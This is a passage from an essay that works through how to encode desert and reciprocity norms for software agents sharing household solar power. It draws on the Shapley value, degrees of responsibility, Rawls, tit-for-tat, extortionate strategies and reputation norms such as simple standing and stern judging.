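Contribution takes the least data to measure, because one meter per house is enough. It is harder to measure when agents work on the same task in turn. The philosopher Michael Boylan imagines two puzzle makers. One receives a puzzle that is 80% complete and finishes it. The other starts from nothing, completes 80% and stops. People commonly credit the one who finished, though that person did only a quarter as much work. Counting the pieces each one placed would give more credit to the one who started from nothing, which seems fairer unless an unfinished puzzle is no use to anyone. In a pool of processors, the machine that finishes a job likewise gets the credit if the log records only which machine completed it.

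One measure of effort is contribution divided by capacity, on which A, B and E score 1, C scores 0 and D has no defined score. Dividing the pool in proportion to these scores gives A, B and E 40 units each. E doubles its 20 units, but A gets back 10 fewer than it put in and would do better on its own. One solution is to change M instead of B, by returning everyone's contribution and dividing only the 20 surplus units in proportion to effort. A then receives 56.7 units, B 36.7 and E 26.7.

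The ratio also depends on agents reporting their capacity honestly, and they have a reason to understate it. Other measures of effort also have problems. If members of a processor pool earned credit for computing time, a member whose badly written program took ten hours to do a one-hour job would earn ten times as much as one whose program took an hour. Philosophers usually add that effort must aim at something worthwhile, but that condition would not rule out the slow program.

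If ability is the basis for reward, C receives 27.7 units for panels whose output it kept. Ability is more useful for assigning work than for dividing rewards. The philosopher Norman Daniels separates who merits a job from what rewards the job should carry. The fastest processor in a pool may be the right one for the hardest calculation without deserving a larger share of the rewards.

Compliance is the only basis in the table that gives D a share, because D fulfils its duty to contribute "what it can". Econlib's *Rules and Justice* argues that desert is closely connected to rules. The fastest runner deserves first prize because the rules of the race make speed the relevant fact, and the competitors legitimately relied on those rules. But any fault in a duty carries over to a norm that rewards compliance with it. If the duty were instead to transfer at least one unit, D would breach it every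 round and deserve nothing. According to the chapter, rules create claims of desert only when people have voluntarily accepted them, and D would have had good reason to refuse that one. Compliance is also a crude measure, since A and E earn the same 30 units.

Usefulness measures a contribution by what it does for the others. The table assumes that a unit delivered in the evening is worth two delivered at noon, and that only E delivers in the evening. E's 20 units then count as 40, which gives the same shares as when E falsely reported 40 units. E can therefore gain as much by winning a dispute about the weights as by winning one about the meter.

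Usefulness as a basis for desert also tends to become a question about incentives. Henry Sidgwick described a utilitarian reading of desert, on which calling a service deserving means that rewarding it will encourage more such services. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a reward can be expedient but undeserved, as when giving a hostage-taker half an hour of television time would save a dozen lives. Offering C a bonus for joining might likewise benefit the pool, but C would not deserve more than B, who contributed without one.

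David Hume doubted that people could apply any standard of merit reliably, because they misjudge each other and overrate themselves. Defenders of desert can reply that the facts are easier to establish in small settings. A metered pool of five houses is close to the best case for measuring contribution, but the meters do not measure how much power each household could have given, or how much the power it gave mattered to somebody else.

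### The Shapley value

Simple proportion credits every contributed unit with the same 20% gain, although no member can produce the gain alone. In 1951, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced a way of dividing such joint gains that measures each member's contribution by the difference it makes to the total, averaged over all the circumstances in which it might have joined.

Suppose the members join one at a time and each receives whatever its arrival adds. If A comes first, it adds 50. If B comes next, it adds 46, because the gain now applies to both contributions and the total rises to 96. E then adds 24, bringing the total to 120. A, B and E would add different amounts in a different order, but C and D add nothing whenever they arrive.

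| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | E adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, E | 50 | 46 | 24 |
| A, E, B | 50 | 36 | 34 |
| B, A, E | 66 | 30 | 24 |
| B, E, A | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| E, A, B | 64 | 36 | 20 |
| E, B, A | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 58.3 | 36.3 | 25.3 |

The averages are the Shapley values. In general, let v(S) be what a group S would produce by itself, |S| the number of members in it, and n the number of members in the pool. The value for member *i* is

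φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every group S that does not include *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the group, and the first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*.

The case for this formula rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole product.
- Symmetry: two members who would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
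- Null player: a member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the members run two pools and combine the accounts, each member's share is the sum of its shares in the two pools.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four, and the pool shows why. The pool's output can be split into pieces, each belonging to one group. A, B and E produce 50, 30 and 20 alone, so those are their individual pieces. A and B together produce 96, which is 16 more than they do separately, so the pair has a piece of 16. The same calculation gives 14 for A and E, and 10 for B and E. These pieces add up to 140, but the three members together produce only 120, so the trio has a piece of −20.

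Each piece can be treated as a small pool. By the null player axiom, anyone outside a group gets none of that group's piece. Symmetry gives the group's members equal parts, and efficiency requires those parts to add up to the piece. By additivity, A's total is the sum of its parts, 50 + 8 + 7 − 6.7 = 58.3. The axioms determine every step, so any rule that satisfies them must give A this amount.

Simple proportion divides the surplus as 10, 6 and 4 among A, B and E, and an equal split would give each 6.7. With three contributors, the Shapley value falls exactly halfway between these two divisions, so A gets 1.7 units less than under proportion, B gets 0.3 more and E gets 1.3 more. With two contributors it would split the surplus equally, and with ten it would be eight-ninths of the way from an equal split to proportion. In a large pool of this kind, the households could use simple proportion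 and get nearly the same result.

The difference is larger when one member is indispensable. Suppose A owns the joint battery and there is no gain without A. The metered transfers stay the same, but A's value rises to 61.7, while B's falls to 34.7 and E's to 23.7. If the households doubt that A deserves more for owning the battery, they should define v as if the battery belonged to everyone.

Defining v is the hard part in practice. The meters record only what the actual group produced, so a model has to estimate the output of every other possible group. Five members can form 31 groups, and thirty can form more than a billion. The model also has to use what members actually transferred. If v assumes that everyone transfers their full capacity, C earns 36.2 units from a hypothetical pool of 156.

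The null player axiom gives C and D nothing and does not distinguish them, because refusal to contribute and inability to contribute both leave every group's output unchanged. That is reasonable for measuring credit for the output, but using the result to divide the whole pool also assumes that producing power is the only ground for receiving it. The households can accept all four axioms as an account of desert and still set aside part of the pool for other claims before applying them.

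D's Shapley value of zero also depends on which contributions the model includes. If the joint battery were in D's cellar and could not run without D's cooperation, D would no longer be a null player, and its value would be 8.3 units.

### Responsibility for a joint result

The Shapley value can divide credit for a quantity, but sometimes the households need to know who was responsible for an event, such as the pool running short. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, treat responsibility as a matter of degree. In their election example, each person who votes for the winner is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one.

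A person's degree of responsibility for a result is 1 ÷ (k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on that person. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives the example of an election with 11 voters. If the vote is 6–5, any one of the winner's voters could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If it is 11–0, five others would have to switch before one more vote made a difference, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. Anyone who did not help cause the result has a responsibility of 0.

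*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities. In a 6–5 vote, the six winning voters' degrees add up to 6, so a norm would have to divide each voter's degree by that total to get their share of a prize.

In the pool, A, B and E are jointly responsible for reaching the minimum of two contributors. One of the three would have to drop out before either of the others became essential, so each has a responsibility of 1/2, whatever the size of its contribution. Sharing the surplus on this basis would give each 6.7 units, as in an equal split.

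The measure is more informative about the shortage. If C had contributed, the pool's 156 units would have covered the members' total need of 150, so C's refusal has a responsibility of 1. Now suppose A also holds back its 50 units. The pool falls to 60, and neither A nor C could have prevented the shortage alone, although both together could have. Each now has a responsibility of 1/2. C's responsibility has halved because A also held back, even though C behaved the same way in both cases. A norm that based sanctions on this number would therefore punish members less for holding back when others did the same.

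The result also depends on which changes the causal model allows. A model in which D could have delivered 30 units would make D as responsible as C. The model therefore has to include the capacities before the program calculates anything.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect given what it knows. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have none, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If C held back when its forecast gave an even chance that the pool would have enough without C's contribution, its blame for the shortage is 1/2. Measuring blame requires a record of what each agent believed, and an agent could lower its blame by keeping overly optimistic forecasts. The households might prefer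 to judge every agent by one shared forecast.

### Absolute and comparative desert

Even when the basis of desert is settled, "in proportion to desert" can mean two things. In *The Geometry of Desert* (2012), Shelly Kagan distinguishes absolute from comparative desert. Absolute desert concerns how close someone comes to getting what they deserve, regardless of what others get. Comparative desert concerns whether people do equally well by that standard. Kagan writes about how well people's lives go, but the distinction also applies to units of power.

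An absolute norm needs a rate, such as 1.2 units for every unit contributed. A comparative norm needs only the ratio between the contributions, which is 5:3:2 for A, B and E. The two norms give the same shares when the pool holds 120 units, but not if a fault reduces it to 90 or a better battery raises it to 150.

| Units in the pool | Comparative norm: A, B, E | Absolute norm: A, B, E |
|---|---|---|
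| 90 | 45, 27, 18 | 50, 26, 14 |
| 120 | 60, 36, 24 | 60, 36, 24 |
| 150 | 75, 45, 30 | 60, 36, 24, with 30 left over |

With a pool of 150 units, the absolute norm leaves 30 units that no contributor deserves, which the households could give to D. Under the comparative norm, the contributors always get everything. But a manager who wasted half of a 120-unit pool and gave out 30, 18 and 12 would satisfy the comparative norm, and the contributors would have grounds for complaint only under the absolute norm.

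At 90 units, the absolute norm needs a way to score bad results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a simple formula that scores each person as what they get minus the distance between that and what they deserve. As long as nobody gets more than they deserve, this formula gives every division of the 90 units the same total score of 60, whether the loss is spread out or A bears all of it. The figures in the table come from squaring the distances before adding them up, which makes large losses count for more and leads to equal losses of 10 units.

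Kagan's own view of comparative desert would divide the pool differently from the simple ratio. He wants the loss in value to be the same for everyone, and he thinks a shortfall of a given size is worse when it falls on someone more deserving. A would therefore lose fewer than 10 units and E would lose more, whereas under the ratio A loses 15 and E loses 6.

Programmers should avoid a formula that multiplies what each member gets by what it deserves and maximises the total. Every unit given to A adds the most to that total, so the manager would give A all 120 units.

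### Rawls's objection

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that people do not deserve their natural talents, the circumstances they were born into, or even the superior character that enables them to make an effort. On a common reading, he concluded that desert should have no role in distributing goods, because these undeserved advantages affect everything that could serve as a basis for desert. A's large roof is one such advantage. Measuring effort does not avoid the objection, since A may deliver 100% of its capacity only because its owners could afford better software. Some scholars read Rawls more narrowly. Samuel Scheffler thinks he rejected only the idea that people deserve things before anyone has established what justice requires.

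One reply to the objection is that if a basis for desert must itself be deserved, then so must whatever produced it, and the demand never ends. Michael Zuckert argued in 1981 that nobody could then have a just claim to anything, including an equal share. Robert Nozick complained that Rawls attributed everything notable about a person to outside factors and so left no room for their own choices. Nozick's reply works better for the households than for their software, whose settings did come from outside.

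David Miller uses "merit" for admirable qualities and "desert" for cases in which someone is responsible for a result. The distinction suggests that A does not have to deserve its roof, as long as it is responsible for delivering 50 units from it. David Schmidtz allows that someone can deserve an opportunity through what they do after receiving it, as well as through what they did before. A lucky household could then come to deserve its large roof by using it well.

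Peter Celello's entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to forward-looking desert because a future fact cannot support a claim now. A norm can partly avoid this problem with a trial period. The pool might lend E a second battery and let E keep it if deliveries over the next ten rounds reach an agreed level. E's final claim to the battery would then rest on past performance.

The two sides would fill in the B field differently. Miller's distinction supports contribution, provided the agent was responsible for it. Someone who, like Ronald Dworkin, wants to correct for luck but reward choices has reason to prefer effort relative to capacity. *Chance, Merit, and Economic Inequality* proposes using data to isolate luck and so measure desert. For the pool, that could mean predicting each household's output from its roof, panels and weather, and rewarding only the difference between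 actual and predicted output. But any luck missing from the data would then count as desert. If nobody had recorded the tree that shades E's panels, for example, E's lower output would count as a lack of effort.

Someone who accepts Rawls's objection in full would leave the B field empty and judge each division by its effect on the worst-off. Rawls meant his principles for the basic institutions of a society, but a version for the pool shows how far they can depart from desert. Suppose the pool's power is divided equally and there are no sanctions. C then has 54 units if it holds back. If the manager offers C 56 units to contribute, the pool grows to 156 and the other four get 25 each, one more than before. Under Rawls's principle, this arrangement is better than equal shares because D gains from it. Anyone who believes in desert will object that B gave the same 30 units as C and received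 less than half as much.

Miller and Schmidtz treat desert as one principle of justice among several, so neither has to accept that D should get nothing. T. M. Scanlon is more sceptical, and concludes that neither moral merit, effort, socially valuable contribution nor special talent can by itself justify unequal economic benefits. If a fair institution promises larger rewards to some people, they may deserve those rewards, but something other than desert has to justify the institution. As a possible answer, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may deserve to live under such an institution because they need it to flourish.

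The households could adopt division by contribution on either view, and their software would run the same code. The disagreement would matter if they wanted to change the rule. Suppose they vote to divide the pool equally from next month. On Scanlon's view, A has no complaint based on desert if the new rule is fair and not retroactive. If contribution creates desert regardless of the rules, A can object that it will get less than it deserves, even though the households announced the change in advance.

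## Specifying reciprocity: responding to partners and to reputations

Division by contribution, however the households justify it, does not account for the ten units that E lent B. A norm of reciprocity has to specify what B now owes E, what E may do if B never returns the favour, and whether the other households should also respond.

### Tit-for-tat and the cost of one mistake

Suppose that every evening households B and E each decide whether to send the other some power. If both help, each gets a benefit of 3. If neither helps, each gets 1. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. On any single evening, a household gets more by holding back, whatever the other does, but both get more when both help than when neither does.

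The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in which programs played this game repeatedly. As Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, recounts, the simplest strategy won. Tit-for-tat helps in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the partner did in the round before. In the notation for defeasible rules, it looks like this:

```
must_help(X,Y,1)   :- pair(X,Y).
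must_help(X,Y,R+1) :- pair(X,Y), helped(Y,X,R).
```

These rules create a duty to help but no duty to refuse. If B lets E down, E may still help B the next evening. Axelrod's program always retaliated, so a faithful translation needs a further rule that requires refusal. The phrase "do as your partner did" obscures the moral choice between permitting retaliation and requiring it.

Reciprocity also requires that partners be likely enough to meet again. In a simpler version of the game, helping costs the helper *c* and brings the partner *b*. A household that refuses today saves *c* but loses *b* if the two meet again. Under Nowak's condition, the probability of another meeting must therefore exceed *c* ÷ *b*. If help costs 1 and brings 3, that probability must be above one third. A household that is about to leave the pool has no such reason to help.

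Now suppose both households follow tit-for-tat and B's link fails in round 2, so B sends nothing although it meant to. In round 3, E retaliates while B copies E's help from round 2. In round 4, B retaliates for E's refusal while E copies B's help. They keep taking turns refusing. Each round, the one that refuses gets 5 and the one that helps gets 0, so each averages 2.5 instead of 3.

Only another error can end this. During the alternation, one household intends to help and the other intends to refuse. If the refuser helps by accident, both return to helping. If the helper fails, both refuse from then on, until a further error starts the alternation again. When errors in the two directions are equally likely, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual help, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual refusal. The long-run average is

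¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

The error rate does not appear in this calculation, so better equipment postpones the first breakdown but leaves the long-run average at 2.25. Even that figure is optimistic for a power link, because a fault can stop a transfer but will seldom cause one. If errors only ever turn help into refusal, nothing ends mutual refusal once it begins, and the average falls to 1.

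### Forgiveness, contrition and changing course

Generous tit-for-tat always returns help and sometimes helps a partner that has refused. It has to forgive often enough to prevent long runs of retaliation, but not so often that partners gain by refusing.

Let *g* be the probability that E forgives a refusal. If B refuses once and then goes back to helping, it gains 5 − 3 = 2 in the first round. In the next round E retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, and B then gets 0 instead of 3. Refusing once does not pay as long as

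2 ≤ 3 × (1 − *g*), which means *g* ≤ 1/3

E must also guard against a partner that never helps. Such a partner gets 5 when E forgives and 1 when E does not, for an average of 1 + 4*g*. This average is at most 3 if *g* is at most one half. The limit of one third is stricter, so it is the highest safe rate. The same reasoning in the simpler game gives Nowak's formula, 1 − *c* ÷ *b*.

If agents forgive one third of refusals, a single mistake leads on average to two further refusals before one of them forgives. If 1% of moves go wrong, the average payoff is about 2.97, compared with 2.25 under plain tit-for-tat. If E instead forgave half of all refusals, B could refuse every other round and average 3.25, while E would average 2.

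Contrite tit-for-tat avoids the lottery by keeping track of who was at fault. It gives each household a standing, a record that marks it as innocent or guilty under the norm, so that justified refusals do not count against it:

```
may_refuse(X,Y,R+1) :- guilty(Y,X,R), not guilty(X,Y,R).
guilty(X,Y,R) :- pair(X,Y), closed(R), not helped(X,Y,R),
                 not may_refuse(X,Y,R).
```

When B's link fails, B becomes guilty towards E, and E may refuse B once without becoming guilty itself. B may not refuse E, so it helps, and both are innocent again by the end of the round. This works only if the two households agree about what happened. If B's meter recorded a transfer that E's meter missed, each will consider the other guilty, and contrition cannot stop them from refusing each other.

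Win-stay, lose-shift doesn't require judging who was at fault. A household repeats its last move if it got 3 or 5 and changes it if it got 0 or 1. B's failure gets it 5, so it refuses again, while E gets 0 and switches from helping to refusing. Both then get 1, so both switch back to helping. The table gives the payoffs of B and E, in that order, for the three rules that involve no chance.

| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 (B's link fails) | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
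|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Nowak reports that tit-for-tat is good at starting cooperation among defectors and win-stay, lose-shift is better at maintaining it afterwards. But with the payoffs used here, win-stay, lose-shift is barely safe. Against a partner that never helps, it alternates between helping and refusing, so the partner gets 5 and 1 in turn and averages 3, the same as it would get by cooperating.

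It is also hard to defend as a rule of justice. If B is paired with a household that always helps and B's link fails, B gets 5 for the accidental refusal and keeps refusing because that move won. Contrite tit-for-tat would have B make amends.

### Exploiting a partner that cooperates

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies for the same game that look reciprocal and guarantee their user the larger part of the gains. One of them fixes B's long-run gain above 1, the payoff for mutual refusal, at three times E's. B needs to remember only the last round, and helps with these probabilities:

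- 11/13 if both helped
- 1/2 if only B helped
- 7/26 if only E helped
- 0 if neither helped

Because the two gains rise together, E earns most by always helping. B then helps in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73, while E averages 1.91. Press and Dyson called such strategies extortionate because E does better by accepting these bad terms than by refusing every time, which would earn it only 1.

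Tit-for-tat is immune because it holds the two players' long-run payoffs equal, and the only equal payoffs that satisfy B's three-to-one ratio are 1 and 1. However, a tit-for-tat player gives up the extra 0.91 it would have earned by submitting.

Two extortioners who meet also end up with 1 each, so extortion does less well once it becomes common. According to Quanta Magazine's *Game Theory Explains How Cooperation Evolved* (2015), the biologist Joshua Plotkin applied Press and Dyson's mathematics to a population in which everyone plays a series of games with everyone else, to see whether generosity could return in a setting closer to nature. The pool has features of both settings. Its five households deal with each other repeatedly, as in Plotkin's population, but a household that depends on one neighbour's cable is more like a player in Press and Dyson's two-player game.

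A norm that only requires agents to respond to how their partners treated them permits extortion, because each of the four probabilities depends on what the partner did. The contrite rules forbid extortion, because B refuses to help after 2 out of 13 rounds of mutual help, and each refusal makes B guilty since E has done nothing wrong.

Exploitation can arise without any such design. In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) ran evolutionary simulations of competition between agents with different reciprocal preferences. Earlier work had shown that many kinds of reciprocity could survive evolutionary pressure, and he tested a conjecture that fewer would survive competition with each other. He found that reciprocity was necessary for the best level of cooperation but did not guarantee it. Some populations raced for the "moral high ground" and others went through unstable cycles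 of changing preferences. When he gave agents explicit mechanisms for reciprocating, hierarchies formed in which some cooperators exploited others.

The household that forgives half of all refusals shows how such a hierarchy is possible. It gets 2 per round, while its less forgiving partner gets 3.25. Both are better off than they would be without cooperation, and both could truthfully describe themselves as reciprocators. A check that only counts how many agents cooperate would not detect the difference in their payoffs.

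### When help varies by degree

So far each household has either helped or refused. In practice B can send 10 units, 7 or none, so it is unclear what counts as returning a favour.

Suppose E always returns exactly what it last received, while B returns 3 units plus 40% of what it received. E starts by sending 10. B sends back 7, so E sends 7. B then sends 5.8, then 5.3, and the exchange settles at 5 units each way. If E had started with nothing, B would have sent 3 and the exchange would have climbed to the same 5. B's rule is an example of ambiguous reciprocity, which raises low transfers and lowers high ones. B never plainly refuses, so tit-for-tat has no defection to punish.

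Such rules are central to the theory of super-additive cooperation, which inspired a tournament between teams of language models in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025). The theory rests on evolutionary models with 40 groups of 24 individuals. In these models, two partners take turns transferring any part of an endowment, and each transfer doubles in value. A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a function that sets each later transfer according to the partner's last one.

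Cooperative strategies spread and lasted when the models allowed only functions that always raise transfers, always lower them or copy them exactly. When the models also allowed ambiguous functions, cooperative strategies often spread but never lasted. Extending the relationship from 100 interactions to 1,000 made almost no difference.

This happens because the population slowly loses its resistance to exploitation. Once everyone sends the maximum, it no longer matters how strongly an individual's rule would raise a low transfer, because nobody sends one. The rules then drift, some into forms that ambiguous strategies can exploit. Those strategies bring transfers down, and then strategies that always lower transfers take over.

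Competition between groups often prevented the collapse, since groups that kept cooperating had more resources. An accompanying experiment in Papua New Guinea fits that account. The odds of a higher opening transfer were about six times as great when the partner was from the participant's own group. Partners from the same group also tended to raise each other's transfers, while partners from different groups tended to lower them.

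A pool with a fixed norm is less exposed, because its rules do not mutate. The danger returns if each owner can adjust their own software, and nobody notices a small adjustment while all transfers are high. The households can remove the ambiguity by defining a full return. For instance, they could require at least what the partner sent, up to the sender's capacity. B's return of 7 units for E's 10 would then be a breach.

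### Reputation

Direct reciprocity fails when two agents rarely meet, or when one of them can never return the favour. In indirect reciprocity, an agent that helps another earns a reputation that later brings it help from someone else. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to an economy with money, in which reputation is the currency.

This works only if enough members know each other's reputations. Suppose everyone helps unless they know that the recipient has a bad reputation, and let *q* be the probability of knowing. A member that always helps gets *b* − *c* per exchange. A member that never helps pays nothing and receives *b* only from those who do not know about it, an average of (1 − *q*) × *b*. Helping therefore pays better if

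*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*) × *b*, which means *q* > *c* ÷ *b*

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, a household must know its neighbours' reputations more than a third of the time.

The condition does not specify what gives a member a bad reputation. The simplest norm is image scoring, under which helping gives a member a good reputation and refusing gives it a bad one. Suppose C has a bad reputation for holding back its power. A refuses to help C, as the system intends, so A gets a bad reputation under image scoring. B then refuses to help A because of A's reputation, and gets a bad reputation too. A member can protect its reputation only by helping every member, including C. If enough members do that, free riding becomes advantageous again.

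Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, consider image scoring alongside three other well-studied norms. Each norm assigns the donor a new reputation based on what the donor did and to whom.

| Norm | Refused a bad recipient | Refused a good recipient | Helped a bad recipient | Helped a good recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | bad | bad | good | good |
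| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad | bad | good |

Simple standing repairs the fault in image scoring, because the only way to become bad is to refuse someone good. It takes two rules, where `acted` means that somebody asked X for help in that round:

```
bad(X,R+1) :- refused(X,Y,R), not bad(Y,R).
bad(X,R+1) :- bad(X,R), not acted(X,R).
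```

A can now refuse C and stay good. The `not` makes every newcomer good by default, which helps honest strangers but equally helps a free rider that rejoins under a new name. The rules would also mark D bad for refusing a good neighbour it was unable to help, so they need an exception for inability.

Stern judging differs from simple standing in one morally important cell of the table. If E sends C power during a frost, simple standing leaves E's reputation intact, while stern judging marks E bad for helping someone who deserved to be refused. A household that admires charity should not adopt stern judging, however well it keeps free riders out.

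In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms that sustain cooperation. They allowed a judgement to depend on the donor's current reputation as well, which gives eight cases and 2⁸ = 256 ways of judging them. With 16 rules for when to help, there are 4,096 combinations. Only eight kept cooperation high and stable, and they became known as the "leading eight".

Under all eight norms, anyone who helps a good member is good, so a bad donor can restore its reputation by helping one. Anyone who refuses a good member is bad, and a good member that refuses a bad one stays good. The norms differ only in how they classify a good donor that helps a bad recipient, a bad donor that helps one and a bad donor that refuses one. Each case has two possible verdicts, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. Simple standing and stern judging are among the eight. Image scoring and shunning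 are not, because under them a good member that refuses a bad one becomes bad.

### Disagreement about reputations

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everybody agrees on who is good. Suppose instead that each household keeps its own list, and that A's meter misses one of E's transfers. A then considers E bad and refuses it. B saw the transfer, so it considers E good and A's refusal unjustified. B then refuses A, and anyone who still thinks well of A will condemn B.

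In 2018, Christian Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which every player forms its own opinions from observations that are sometimes wrong. Most of the leading eight strategies were no longer stable. Even when one evolved, cooperation could fall considerably if errors were common.

A short calculation for stern judging shows how disagreement builds up. Two observers watch a donor act. If they agree about the recipient, they will agree about the donor, and if they disagree about the recipient, they will disagree about the donor. Let *a* be the probability that they agree, and let *d* be the probability that exactly one of them makes a mistake. After the next judgement the probability of agreement is

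*a* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*) × *d*

Repeating this step brings the probability ever closer to one half for any *d* above zero, so two observers eventually agree about a household no more often than they would by chance. If each observer errs 1% of the time, the excess over one half falls by half after about 17 judgements of each household. As with tit-for-tat, a lower error rate delays this result but does not prevent it.

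Simple standing is more robust because an observer that sees a household help marks it good, whatever the observer thought of the recipient. Each visible act of help therefore removes earlier disagreements about the helper. A shared record is the more reliable remedy. Smit and Santos assume one in their model and suggest it could come from gossip over an efficient network or from a central judge that watches interactions and broadcasts the results.

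### Norms that judge groups differently

A shared record can still be unfair. Smit and Santos introduce this problem using the example of Airbnb, a rental platform where hosts and guests see each other's ratings and pictures. An earlier investigation found that guests with distinctively African American names had a 12% lower acceptance rate.

In Smit and Santos's model, the population has two groups, and donors decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to benefit a recipient. The norm has two parts, one for dealings within a group and one for dealings between groups. Each part fills the four cells of a row in the table above, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 norms. The two parts are the same in only 16 of them.

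Suppose the pool admits a second street, and the norm uses stern judging within a street and simple standing between streets. A household that helps a free rider from its own street gets a bad reputation, but one that helps a free rider from the other street keeps its good reputation. Agents may then decide purely by reputation and still treat the streets differently, because the reputations depend on addresses.

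Smit and Santos first calculated which combinations of norm and strategy are stable, then let simulated agents learn by trial and error. If the majority group refused to cooperate, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a minority's refusal did not have this effect on the majority. Some norms that favoured a member's own group could support fairly high levels of cooperation and fairness if the agents' strategies favoured the other group. Learning agents reached fair cooperation under fewer norms than the stability analysis allowed. When the benefits of cooperation were low, they reached it only if some agents cooperated from the start.

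Given the last two results, a norm writer cannot assume that agents will reach fair cooperation just because it is provably stable. It would also be unwise to rely on biased strategies to cancel out a biased norm, since the balance would depend on software that the norm writer does not control.

### Rewarding intentions

The norms described so far depend on what an agent did, but people also care why. If E sends B ten units, B may feel grateful, but much less so if E's battery was full and had to discharge somewhere.

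Economists model such reactions as social preferences. Fehr and Charness (2024) define an agent as having social preferences if its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, depends on somebody else's payoff as well as its own. *Understanding Social Preferences* models a person's concern for another with three parameters: one weight when the person is ahead, one when they are behind, and a change in the weight when the other has misbehaved. The data came from 29 games in which 467 participants made 1,697 decisions. Charness reports that participants stopped being willing to sacrifice for a fair outcome when others were unwilling to do so, and sometimes punished unfair behaviour.

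Such a preference is easy to program. Suppose B puts a weight of 0.4 on E's payoff and 0.6 on its own, and helping lowers B's payoff by 1 and raises E's by 3. Helping then changes B's utility by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.6, so B helps. If E's misbehaviour shifts the weights to 0.2 on E's payoff and 0.8 on B's own, the change is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, and B refuses. The programmer still has to define misbehaviour.

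Matthew Rabin proposed one in 1993. He measured kindness by comparing what an agent gives with what it could have given. In the game between B and E, a household whose partner is helping can give that partner either 3 or 0. The midpoint is 1.5, so helping has a kindness of (3 − 1.5) ÷ 3 = +½ and refusing has a kindness of −½. An agent's utility is then

own payoff + partner's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

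If B expects E to be kind, B gets 3 + ½ × 1½ = 3.75 by helping and 5 + ½ × ½ = 5.25 by refusing, so it still refuses. If all the payoffs are divided by ten, helping gives 1.05 and refusing gives 0.75, so B helps. In Rabin's theory, kindness influences behaviour more when less is at stake, and a programmer who uses the formula has to choose how many units of power one unit of kindness is worth.

On this definition, an agent with only one option is neither kind nor unkind. A battery wired to discharge into B's house earns no gratitude, and D is not unkind for sending nothing when it has nothing to send. Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher took a middle position in 2006, in which a good or bad outcome still counts when the agent had no real choice, but counts for less.

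These theories require more information than a transfer log provides. To judge E's ten units, B must estimate what else E could have sent and what E expected B to do in return. A partner may also help only to get help back later, and its transfers would look the same in the log. *Rethinking Reciprocity* (Malmendier, 2020) also questions whether rewarding good intentions is the right model of human reciprocity. Many people who appear generous share reluctantly and avoid situations where they could share. If some people return favours reluctantly too, a machine that copied their behaviour would be copying a response to pressure.

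### Agents that infer motives

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, described an agent in 2025 that tries to work out its partners' motives. The agent, called the Bayesian Reciprocator, values other agents' payoffs only to the extent that it believes they share its way of valuing others:

utility of *i* = payoff of *i* + Σ (payoff of *j* × *i*'s belief that *j* is the same type)

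The agent starts with a 50% belief that a stranger is like itself and divides the rest among the other types it knows about, such as selfish and altruistic agents. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, the agent helps whenever its belief is above one third, so it begins by helping. If the stranger refuses to help even once without a reason, the belief falls below 5% and the agent stops helping.

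The same refusal has a different effect if the agent refused first. A selfish partner would then refuse, but so would another Reciprocator that had become suspicious. To tell these apart, the agent must estimate what its partner believes about it. Standing handles justified refusals with a rule, whereas this agent infers from everything it has seen whether a refusal was justified.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Reciprocator on randomly generated decisions, no two alike, with an average benefit of 5 and an average cost of 1. The population had ten agents, more successful types reproduced more often, and 2.5% of actions went wrong. When each pair interacted at least three times, the Reciprocator became the most common type. With nine interactions, it outcompeted selfish agents as long as fewer than 30% of actions went wrong.

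In the test of indirect reciprocity, each pair of agents met only once, but other agents could watch. Cooperation survived even when more than 20% of actions went wrong. Mistaken observations did far more damage, and selfish agents took over at an error rate of 7.5%. Everyone sees the same action even when it is a mistake, but an agent that misperceives an action forms different beliefs from the rest and still assumes that everyone saw what it saw.

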